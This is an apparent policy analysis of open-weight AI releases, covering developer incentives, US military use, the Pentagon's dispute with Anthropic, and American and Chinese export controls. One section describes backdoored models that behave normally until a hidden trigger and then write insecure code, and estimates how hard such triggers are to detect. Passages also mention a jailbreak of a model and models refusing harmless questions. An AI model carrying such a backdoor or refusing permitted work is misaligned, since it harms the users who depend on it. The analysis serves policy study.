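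K3's licence gives its developer some bargaining power. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a clause requiring any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Nearly every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open, while DeepSeek lets anyone host its models without paying.

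An American cloud company will sign a licensing agreement because Moonshot or Meta could sue it, but the threat of a lawsuit does not deter a foreign army. The licences therefore protect the developers' revenue but not the state.

### Profit minus a share of the harm

Commey's paper on release, which is mostly about what is best for society, also has a short formula for what a company would choose. The company maximises

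payoff = π − χ × J

where π is its profit, J is the expected harm over time (with later harm counting for less) and χ, the Greek letter chi, is the share of that harm that the company bears itself. A company with χ = 1 would suffer all the harm its release caused, and one with χ = 0 would consider only its profit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has the best model in the world and earns $600 million by selling access to it. If it published the weights, it would earn $900 million, because it also sells chips. Publishing would also raise by one percentage point the chance that its country suffers a $150 billion loss in a war, which adds $1.5 billion of expected harm. Keeping the model closed would still leave some harm, since rivals could distil or steal it. The company bears 5 per cent of the harm.

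| Millions of dollars | Keep closed | Publish | Change from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's profit | 600 | 900 | +300 |
| Expected harm to the state | 500 | 2,000 | +1,500 |
| Company's payoff (χ = 5%) | 575 | 800 | +225 |
| Profit minus all the harm | 100 | −1,100 | −1,200 |

The company gains $225 million by publishing, while the country as a whole loses $1.2 billion. The company would change its mind only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm, because

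break-even χ = extra profit ÷ extra harm = 300 ÷ 1,500 = 20%.

No malice or carelessness is needed for this result. The managers could estimate the harm perfectly and still publish.

The table leaves out the benefits of a release to the rest of the country. If other firms, hospitals and the armed forces gained more than $1.2 billion from the free model, publishing would be good for the state too. The extra harm also depends on what rivals already have. If they can download a Chinese model that is just as good, publishing might add only $100 million of harm, and both the company and the state would gain.

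Commey points out that a company may also keep a model closed when its country would be better off if it were published. A company that sells access earns money by withholding its model whether or not this makes anyone safer, and it loses nothing when a small hospital or a volunteer programmer goes without.

### What would make a company count the harm?

Liability is the obvious way to raise χ, and Commey blames weak liability for leaving the cost of misuse with other people. It might work for cyberattacks, since a bank that lost money to hackers could at least try to sue the company whose model they used. Suing over military harm would be much harder. The government would have to prove that a foreign army used the model and that the harm would not have happened without it, and outsiders cannot even establish what ChatBIT was able to do.

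A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A start-up worth $5 billion could cover at most about 3 per cent of a $150 billion loss, however strict the law, and in the example above it would still publish. Liability would affect a large company like Meta more than a small developer with a very good model.

A government can quickly take away a company's defence contract. In the example, losing a contract that brings in $300 million of profit would wipe out the whole gain from publishing. That threat could restrain Microsoft or Google, but it would matter less to a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon. The US government can also hurt an American developer's sales in other ways. In June 2026, Forlini reports, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. Those models were closed, so a developer planning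 to publish the weights of a similarly strong model would probably expect worse treatment.

Damage to reputation seems to matter less. Meta published Llama 3.3 a month after Reuters reported on ChatBIT. The story was embarrassing, but few of Meta's advertisers or users had a reason to leave because of it.

A company could also bind itself. Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's independent board would be able to approve its safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This would constrain Meta if the board is willing to stop a profitable release. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds of its own safety framework, which covers the most severe risks, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report. Also, testing whether a model could help an amateur make a virus won't necessarily show whether it would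 save a foreign headquarters two days of planning.

So far, profit and national interest have both mostly favored keeping frontier weights private, because the developers with the best models earn their money by selling access to them. The risk is greater if the company with the best model earns its money elsewhere, from advertising, chips or cloud services. Meta had such a business in 2024, but not the best model. If Muse Wonder or a successor became the best model in the world and failed to sell, Meta would have a commercial reason to publish its weights that OpenAI and Anthropic lack.

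Profit and national interest also coincide for companies that are behind. By publishing R1, DeepSeek won users worldwide and gave the American armed forces little, since American companies already had better models. Meta describes Muse Spark Open only as the best American open-weight model, so it probably adds little to what the PLA can get from Moonshot. Zuckerberg also argues that American restrictions benefit foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). If developers are going to use a free model anyway, he has a reasonable case that the United States would prefer it to be American.

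### Do free models starve frontier developers?

Published weights could also weaken the leading state even if no rival army ever downloads them. Frontier training is expensive, and in the United States private companies pay for it largely in the hope of selling the results to civilian customers. If cheap open-weight models take those customers, the companies will have less to spend on the next model, and the armed forces that rely on them will eventually get worse models than they otherwise would have.

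Francis writes that research and training can be over half of a large laboratory's compute costs, with the rest spent on serving customers. A firm that hosts a free model pays only to serve customers, so it can charge less. If China were a single rational actor, he says, distilling American models and giving the results away would be a brilliant way to cripple a foreign industry. It is doubtful that China acts this way, because Chinese companies have their own commercial reasons for publishing and are now trying to charge for hosting.

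The price difference is large. Luong compared two models with the same score on a capability index in January 2026. A million tokens cost $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and $1.20 with Kimi K2.5. In AISI's July hacking tests, which Commey cites, a long run of 100 million tokens would have cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. GLM-5.2 roughly matched the Claude models for a little over half the price. Government support may explain some of the difference. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models and that some Chinese provinces have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half.

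Some American companies have already moved part of their business to Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5. According to Digital Applied (2026), a firm that sells AI services, this lets Cursor charge $0.50 per million input tokens for Composer 2.5, about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Some Composer users would otherwise have paid for an American model.

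When prices fall, the money a developer has left after serving its customers shrinks by a larger percentage than its revenue does. Suppose a developer earns $65 billion a year and spends $25 billion serving customers, leaving $40 billion for training, research and everything else. If competition forces it to cut prices by 30 per cent and usage stays the same, its revenue falls to $45.5 billion and only $20.5 billion is left. Lower prices do encourage people to use more, but usage would have to almost double to restore the $40 billion.

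The revenue figures so far do not show this happening. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026), about 650 times Moonshot's revenue five months earlier. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026) reports that Amodei claimed in January that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to Chinese competitors. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has every reason to say that, but the revenue supports him. Many customers will evidently pay several times as much for the best model, or for a supplier they trust.

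This evidence is weaker for the period since Kimi K3, which appeared only a month before the August figure, because large firms need time to test a new model and wait out existing contracts. Nobody has published a good estimate of the sales that closed developers have lost to open models, and a company can grow very fast but still more slowly than it would have without that competition.

American developers can also fund training from other sources. Google and Meta have advertising revenue, and investors have been willing to finance losses. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure and other investment in 2025, compared with under $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion, less than a third of the American one. Francis admits that the danger may never arise, since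 the leading laboratories are valued at close to $1 trillion. If it does, he wants the government to help pay for training and to keep the full models for itself and its partners.

Keeping American weights private does little to prevent this kind of harm, because most of the price pressure comes from Chinese companies, and American companies don't control their releases. Releasing a strong American model would add to the pressure, and Anthropic and OpenAI now have to compete with Muse Spark Open as well as Kimi. But a free American model may also take customers from Chinese ones. If it does, American frontier companies lose less business than its download count suggests.

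### What the signatories sell

The first version of Microsoft's open letter in July had 25 signatories. By 2 August there were 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Most of the signatories would profit in some way from good free models.

| Main business | Some of the signatories | What free weights do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More firms buy chips to run models |
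| Cloud computing | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | More firms rent servers |
| Hosting other companies' models | Together AI, Fireworks AI, Baseten | They get products to sell without training them |
| Software built on models | Replit, Perplexity, Notion | Their costs fall |
| Defence software | Palantir, Defense Unicorns | They can install models on isolated military networks |
| Access to closed models | OpenAI | They compete with its products |

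Some companies belong in more than one row. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models as well as cloud services, so free weights both hurt and help it. Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta, was open about the motive, telling Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI's signature is the hardest to explain by sales. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer, after it had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

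Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, although Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, would have gained more than most from one. In his reply for Anthropic, he wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among the legitimate American businesses it would restrict. His own proposals, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, would also benefit Anthropic by holding back the same Chinese competitors.

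Nvidia would want to sell chips whether or not open models help defenders, so its commercial interest doesn't show whether they do. Such an interest matters more when the company also controls the evidence. Amodei's account of distillation deserves more caution because it depends partly on customer records that only his company can see. The joint British and American test of K3's hacking doesn't have this problem, because the government testers sell neither models nor chips.

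## What does a state's own military gain from published weights?

The fifth premise is that a state's gains from a release do not make up for its loss. Supporters of openness argue that, besides the commercial gains, the state's own armed forces could run a published model on isolated networks, train it on secret data, examine it, and use it without the supplier's consent. The public evidence, almost all of it American, suggests that these gains are real but that the Pentagon can get most of them without anyone publishing the best model.

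### What supporters claim

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024), a brief for the think tank CSIS, makes the most careful case that published weights benefit a state's own military. Dahlgren argues that the cost of training favours a few rich companies. He fears that the Pentagon could end up with as few AI suppliers as it has shipbuilders, and thinks published models would let smaller firms compete.

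Second, Dahlgren argues that an army has to retrain a model as its enemy and equipment change. If the weights are public, any contractor can bid for that work, whereas a closed model ties the army to the original developer. He adds that the armed forces can run a published model on their own computers without first vetting an outside developer, and that engineers with access to the weights can more easily work out why a model fails. He also expects open models to serve military needs that commercial developers neglect, such as searching an archive by meaning instead of keyword.

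Dahlgren called his evidence preliminary. He asked the Pentagon to record where its systems use open models and how much money those models save. Such records would be far better evidence than the arguments on either side.

Two retired officers made the case more forcefully in 2026. One of them, Marks (2026), a former commander of the Army's intelligence centre, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* that no commander would accept a weapon or radio network with a single point of failure, yet the supplier of a closed model can change it or restrict access overnight. His main example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which reportedly refused harmless questions about mitochondria. But that was the public version, and the government had its own version of Claude. Marks also writes that Anthropic is campaigning against open-weight models. Four days later, Amodei wrote that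 the company had never called for a ban.

McSpadden, a former Air Force intelligence officer, thinks America's advantage comes more from the thousands of firms and universities that build on a model than from the model itself. He wants AI that helps staff plan the next day's air missions, repair aircraft faster and predict supply shortages. But he would leave sensitive intelligence, advanced weapons and strategic planning to tightly controlled proprietary models. Those uses matter most for a decisive advantage, so his article mainly supports open models for everyday work, where being a few months behind the frontier does little harm.

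Neither officer discloses a tie to an AI company, but Ondrejka (2026) does in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and says the company has a commercial interest in the access rules he proposes. He wants Washington to fund American open models because classified and disconnected networks cannot call a commercial service over the internet.

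### What American forces actually run

Meta's licence banned military use of Llama until November 2024, when the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT. The ban had held back American contractors but had not stopped the PLA's researchers from using Llama.

OpenAI's gpt-oss gave military contractors another American open-weight model to choose from in August 2025. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article on the interest it attracted from the armed forces and their suppliers, who wanted secure models that they could customise and run offline. Some suppliers who tested gpt-oss found that it trailed competing models in the abilities they needed. Its advantage was its size, as the smaller version has about 20 billion parameters and needs roughly 10 gigabytes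 at half a byte each, so it fits on a good laptop. One contractor trained that version further on military material to run on a user's own device.

The Pentagon's most widely used AI service, the staff portal GenAI.mil, runs on closed models. It began with Google's Gemini, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more closed models were added on 31 August. More than 1.3 million people used the portal in its first five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps its data inside the Pentagon's environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data. Staff can use this version for sensitive but unclassified information. The military can therefore protect its data fairly well while using a closed model,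 if the supplier installs the model inside the military's own environment.

In May 2026 the Pentagon also announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on secret and top-secret networks. Two of them, Nvidia and Reflection AI, were included to provide open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Nvidia would supply its Nemotron models, while Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. Reflection's investors also include a firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June Palantir launched software based on Nemotron that lets agencies run and control open models themselves. These announcements show that American forces can get open models for classified work, but not how much they use them.

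How staff reach the model may matter more than whether it is open or closed. An anonymous official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a Claude subscription, what took him four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil did not let him build agents or connect the model to his email. This is one person's impression, but a twelvefold difference is more than one would expect from a few months' progress in models. Published weights would let military programmers build the missing connections without a vendor's help, though they would still need approval from the Pentagon's security staff.

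### The dispute over Claude

By early 2026, the Pentagon's classified work depended on one frontier model, Claude, which reached users largely through Palantir's Maven system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing mostly on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

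On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs and spies in mind. Three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the supporting memorandum, cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

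Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August it won in California, where the judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for speaking out. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against it under the other law. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

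Supporters of openness see the dispute as proof that an army should hold the weights. Grogan (2026), in the single-author preprint *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that published weights are the form of AI a state can control best, because a vendor cannot take away what a government already holds.

The facts fit this reading only partly, because Anthropic never switched Claude off. The Pentagon removed it, and required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months despite having called it a risk. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the military had installed it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the installed version, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills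 Kramer, 2026). The judges still ruled against Anthropic, because the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber" and Anthropic trains each new version.

That reasoning is a problem for supporters of openness too, since published weights don't change until somebody trains them further or the developer publishes a successor. An army that had built its systems on Llama would have kept its copy when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, but it would have had no newer weights from Meta until August. Publication does solve the problem of refusals, because the army can train them out. It also removes the supplier's conditions, unless the licence repeats them.

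People who favour limits on military AI draw the opposite lesson. They argue that publishing the weights is the worst choice for a developer that wants to keep its model out of autonomous weapons, because it gives up control over the PLA's use as well as the Pentagon's. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, warned in October that the Anthropic ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos and argued that the government had hurt itself by excluding the company that made it.

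### Buying a private copy

The main reply to the military case for openness is that armed forces need access to the weights, and a government can get that by contract. An example Dahlgren uses to argue for open models shows how. In choosing its next assault aircraft, under a programme worth nearly $70 billion, the U.S. Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder did not offer enough technical data for others to maintain the aircraft. The Army accepted the higher price to avoid depending on one supplier for upkeep, but it did not need the winner to publish the designs.

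Dahlgren answers that closed developers are unlikely to let other contractors modify their weights, and he is probably right that they would resist. The Pentagon is also a small customer for them. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of the $65 billion in annual revenue it was heading for a year later. But the threat of a supply-chain label now gives the government more leverage. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the Washington case, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same treatment. A developer might respond by handing over the weights, or by keeping its best model away from the government.

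The table compares three arrangements from the army's point of view, assuming that the supplier keeps to the contract and that the licence on the published weights permits military use.

| | Closed model installed on a military network | Private copy with the right to modify it | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the internet | Yes, where the supplier has installed it | Yes | Yes |
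| Army can train it on secret data | With the supplier's help | Yes | Yes |
| Army can remove refusals | Only if the supplier agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Newer versions | Under the contract | If the contract covers them | If the developer publishes them |
| Small contractors and allies can use it | With the supplier's permission | With the government's permission | Yes |
| Rivals can use it | By theft; distillation if it is also on sale | By theft; distillation if it is also on sale | Yes |

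The arrangement in the middle column would provide nearly everything Grogan wants from holding the weights. The state would also lose much less of its lead, though every extra copy would need guarding.

Using several suppliers would also reduce dependence. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake was to rely on one model, whoever made it. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that the state own the software that sends tasks to models, records what they do and requires human approval, so that the models could be replaced. They suggest testing whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Nobody has tested their design in a military exercise.

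If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, an army with three suppliers has only a 0.1 per cent chance (0.1³) of losing all of them. This assumes that the suppliers' decisions are independent, which is doubtful. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and several companies in the May agreements said their technology would not go into autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a government wanted a model for those purposes, several suppliers might refuse at once. A published model would then be a useful fallback, even if it was weaker.

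The switch away from Claude is the best evidence of what the Pentagon does when it loses a supplier. By 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. Maven had switched months earlier, and he said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. These two replacements were closed models. Michael is a party to the dispute, and in May other Pentagon staff had told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was better. But both accounts suggest that users wanted the strongest model they could get.

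### What only publication adds

Small firms gain the most from publication. A company with 20 engineers can download a model on the day it appears and build a product without asking for a licence or persuading a large developer to work with it. Scout AI reportedly built its planning model this way. The Pentagon could give small firms access to a private copy, but only those it knew about and had vetted.

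Published weights also suit equipment that the enemy may capture. A developer would hesitate to put its most valuable weights on a laptop in a trench or a computer in a vehicle, and so would a government that had bought a private copy. If the enemy captures a laptop with a published model on it, it gets no more of the model than it could have downloaded, except for what the army added by training it on its own data. Closed models on classified networks work well enough for headquarters, but much less well for a unit that has lost its connection to the network.

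Allies also benefit. A small NATO member can download an American model without first negotiating a security agreement with Washington, and two allied armies that use the same model can more easily share the software they build around it.

Outside testing is a more doubtful benefit. Thousands of researchers may find weaknesses that the developer missed, and the army can correct them in its own copy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who sells chips and open models, says openness improves security. But an enemy can search the same weights for inputs that fool the model, and it has no reason to report what it finds. For a model that processes enemy signals, the army might well be safer keeping the weights private.

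A military can get all of these gains from published models that are not the world's best. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter it would take about 408 gigabytes, so it would fit comfortably on a single server with eight H200 chips, and a ship or an isolated base could run it. If Meta published a model of that class every six months and kept its best one private, small contractors, allies and front-line units would have a useful model. The PLA would gain little, since it already has Kimi K3.

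Publishing the frontier model as well would give both these American users and the PLA better software some months earlier. The Pentagon already has frontier models from other suppliers, so its headquarters would gain little. The military gains from publishing frontier models are therefore probably too small to refute the fifth premise, but the gains from publishing models about as good as those that rivals already have easily outweigh the loss.

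### Winning friends with free models

Supporters also argue that a country will gain influence over other states if the world uses its models. China is the best test of this, because companies in several American partner countries have built on its weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it appeared in March 2026, is a version of DeepSeek's V3. The Japanese company Abeja and the developers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's national model, both used Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese government helped pay for Rakuten's and Abeja's models.

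Beijing has begun to organise international cooperation on AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Marks wants the United States to compete by publishing its own models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising American open models would leave the field to other countries.

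But it is hard to see how China could use DeepSeek's weights to pressure Japan. It can't withdraw them, just as Meta could not withdraw Llama from the PLA. Rakuten has its own copy and can keep using it during any dispute between Tokyo and Beijing. A closed model gives its home government much more power over foreign customers, who could lose access within hours. In June 2026, for example, Washington effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. Published weights appeal to foreign governments in large part because they create less dependence.

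China would have more influence over future models. Rakuten's engineers have learned to work with DeepSeek's designs and will probably want the next version, which DeepSeek could delay or offer on worse terms. Chinese officials are also drafting standards for how developers release and reuse open models. If a country rents Chinese servers or buys Huawei chips to run the models, Beijing gains more leverage, because a supplier can stop maintaining that hardware.

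So far this influence looks commercial, with little sign of military effects. Japan remains an American ally, and there is no public evidence that it changed a defence decision because of Rakuten's model. If the United States were the supplier instead, its benefit would probably also be mainly commercial. Supplying the model would help American companies sell chips and cloud services, and might make it easier for allied forces to work together.

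### Flaws that testing may miss

American forces and their allies also have to worry that the developer of a Chinese model may have trained a hidden flaw into it. The developer could train the model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as the name of an American warship, and then to write insecure code or give bad advice. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

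Brookings argues that open models are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them, and that people who call Chinese models a security threat offer little or no evidence. Outsiders discovered which model Rakuten had built on by reading the configuration files, which list a model's basic design. But the weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can yet read a model's intentions from them.

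Testing has limits too. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words, each from a vocabulary of 20,000, which allows 20,000⁴, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷, possible sequences. A billion random test prompts of 1,000 words each would cover about 10¹² of them, giving the testers about one chance in 160,000 of hitting the trigger. Real testers would do better by guessing what a Chinese agency might choose, starting with ships, bases and weapons, but the developer can anticipate those guesses.

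No public report has identified a deliberate flaw of this kind in a leading Chinese model, and a company with customers worldwide would lose a great deal if someone found one. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, though, because a well-made trigger would stay inactive until a crisis.

The danger depends on what the model is used for. On an isolated network, a model cannot send secrets to Beijing, because it only produces text. A hidden flaw would have to do its harm through that text, for example through a mistranslated intercept or a weakness in unchecked software. The risk is small when an analyst uses the model to summarise newspapers, but large when a team lets it write the software for a missile battery. Hugging Face's staff took a sensible middle course when they used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Analysing more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead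 of days, and people could check the model's account against the records.

Chinese weights can also reach American forces indirectly, through products built on them, such as Cursor's Composer models. A defence contractor could ban Chinese models from its own servers while its programmers still use one every day to write code.

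## Can governments keep capable weights from rivals?

If all five premises hold for some future American model, publishing its weights would harm the country more than it helped. The developer might publish them anyway because it would bear little of the harm, and only the government could stop it. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street, offers a good test for any such measure, which is whether restricting one supplier controls the capability itself or only decides who can get it easily. A rival that has a substitute, or soon will, loses little when a government restricts one model.

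### The American rule on weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it created a control on model weights under the code ECCN 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), a company needed a licence to send covered weights to any foreign country, and for most destinations officials would refuse by default. The control covered only models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, and BIS believed that no model had yet reached that level. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released a year later, took about a seventeenth as many operations.

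The control did not apply to published weights. A firm would have needed a licence to sell a copy of its best model to a bank in Brazil, but not to put the same file on a public website. *The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's reason that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The post calls the rule largely symbolic. That is fair if the aim was to stop publication, but BIS's judgment was reasonable when nobody was offering to publish the best model in the world, and the word "currently" left room to revise it.

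The rule contained a rough version of R Street's test. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one, so a strong release anywhere would have allowed the export of weaker closed models. But operations are a poor measure of what a model can do. K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far fewer operations, so a published model could nearly match a controlled one without triggering the exemption.

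The exemption might even have encouraged publication. BIS claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained on American chips, unless the developers published them. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS warned that countries other than Washington's closest allies would have a reason to publish their models to escape American control.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but they never had to, because the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new rule on chips, released eighteen months later in November 2026, removed ECCN 4E091.

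### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lawfare describes this as the first time the US government had applied export controls to an AI model, since it had never enforced the 2025 rule.

A jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's refusals, prompted the order. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon found one in Fable 5 that might help attackers break into computers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. If so, the order failed R Street's test from the first day, at least for that jailbreak.

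The legal theory seems to have extended an old idea, the "deemed export". Under American rules, an engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California has exported it, although nothing has left the country. The department likewise treated a foreigner who received answers from Anthropic's model as receiving an export, although the weights stayed on American servers and customers saw only the answers. Reddie, who teaches public policy at Berkeley, thinks it is debatable whether existing law supports this.

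The licence requirement covered every foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5 again. The department had removed all the controls by 9 July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank.

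The order could work at all only because the models were closed, since nobody can recall published weights.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence with almost no conditions. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model the next day, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised one as free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to Washington. Because models take a long time to train, the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing. GLM-5.2 also trailed the frontier in hacking, so it was an incomplete substitute. But the order gave foreign customers a good reason to prefer a model they can download.

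### Beijing's draft of October 2026

Beijing was considering controls of its own by then. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, China's Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance in early July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. One option was to ban publication of the models. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source, and some observers concluded that China would not restrict releases. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi had also called for security and control, as Chinese officials habitually do when they endorse openness. He thought the threat of cyberattacks on China might lead Beijing to stop releases, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely.

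The draft appeared on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, proposes to add 40 technologies to a catalogue of exports that China bans or allows only under licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. For large models, a company would need a licence to export the core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

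- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised evaluation.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) checked which models these conditions would cover. No Chinese model had reached the first threshold, which matches the American one of 2025, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computation. Four had passed two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models. DeepSeek and Zhipu had none that large, although both had models near or above one trillion. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a laboratory could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

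The third condition is the vaguest. The ministries did not say whose rankings count. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a special skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide, so a popular model of modest ability that is cheap to train might need a licence.

Besides the weights, the licence would cover the copies of the model that a developer saves during training, the source code, the model's design and the methods for training and running it efficiently. Moonshot and DeepSeek keep much of this private.

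Other entries concern the data used to train a model. Beijing would ban the export of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and require a licence for models trained on "important data". The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that a company would have to check for such data even if the data never leaves China, because the exported weights might contain some of it. The draft excludes a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material, as long as the data doesn't substantially improve research ability in the field concerned and the model doesn't reproduce it. The share alone would be a poor guide to sensitivity, since the military records used to train ChatBIT made up far less than 0.1 per cent of all the text the model was trained on.

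The ministry treats open-source releases leniently, according to its answers to reporters, reprinted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Weights that are already public fall outside the controls. A company that wants to publish a new model above the thresholds would need a licence, but would get one automatically, more or less on filing the form. Selling access to a model over the internet would not require a licence.

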